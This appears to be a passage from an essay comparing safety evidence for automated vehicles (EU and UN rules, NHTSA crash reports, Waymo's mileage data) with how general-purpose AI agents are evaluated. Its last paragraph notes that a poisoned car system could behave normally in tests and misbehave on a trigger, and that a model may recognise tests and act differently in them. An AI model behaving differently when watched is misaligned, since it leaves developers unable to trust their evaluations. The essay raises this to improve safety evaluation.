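Regulators in Europe accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is reliable. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, lets a manufacturer support its safety argument with simulation, particularly for situations that are difficult to create on a track, but the manufacturer must compare the simulator's results with physical tests. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) is more detailed and requires an assessment of what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive.

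These rules concern whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. Singh and colleagues ask the same question, but under the rules a regulator can refuse approval if the evidence is missing.

In the United States, much of the federal evidence comes from crash reports filed after release. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California has required reports since 2014 from companies that test on its public roads. NHTSA can investigate a defect and press for a recall, as it did with the school buses.

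The federal reports have a serious gap because companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes of the kind people would have reported, but it could not work out whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

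### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Crash counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven, and the same problem applies to every kind of AI system. If a company discloses 12 serious incidents with its agents, nobody can tell whether that is many or few without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. AI developers could publish both numbers, as Waymo does for crashes and miles. They could also keep the forecasts they made before release so that others can compare them with the results.

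AI developers could also copy the sequence of stages used to test automated vehicles, with the same attention to which conditions become real at each stage. Zhu and Cai point out that much of the current evidence on whether AI agents can recover from mistakes comes from environments that somebody can reset. This is like a car company having plenty of simulator results but few road tests.

Other parts of the method depend on what driving is like. A taxi company can choose its streets, map them and keep its cars off motorways until it has tested them there, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't list the agent's tasks in advance because users keep inventing new ones. Engineers can also calculate a car's stopping distance and check the result by measurement, but they have no formula for how a supplier will react to an agent's email.

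Crashes are easier to count than most of the harm an AI agent can do. A collision happens at a known time and place and leaves visible damage. An error in a company's accounts may go unnoticed for years, and the company may never learn that an agent caused it. Agent developers also have no human baseline comparable to the crash rate for drivers. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and the authorities record the deaths, but nobody knows how often office workers leak confidential files.

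Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This argument for releasing a system before its safety is certain works for cars because each crash does limited harm and the company can stop the service if its safety record worsens. The argument is weaker for an AI system that could cause a disaster in a single incident, because the data would come too late to prevent it.

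The last difference is that the reality gap is harder to diagnose in a general-purpose model than in a car. If a car brakes well in the simulator and badly on the road, the engineers can look for what the simulator got wrong, correct it and expect the next forecast to be better. A car's software does not check whether the road is real, although an attacker could deliberately poison it so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves when it detects a certain object. A general-purpose model may recognise a test without anyone's help and behave differently in it, in which case the developer can't tell how much of the gap comes from the simulator and how much from the model.
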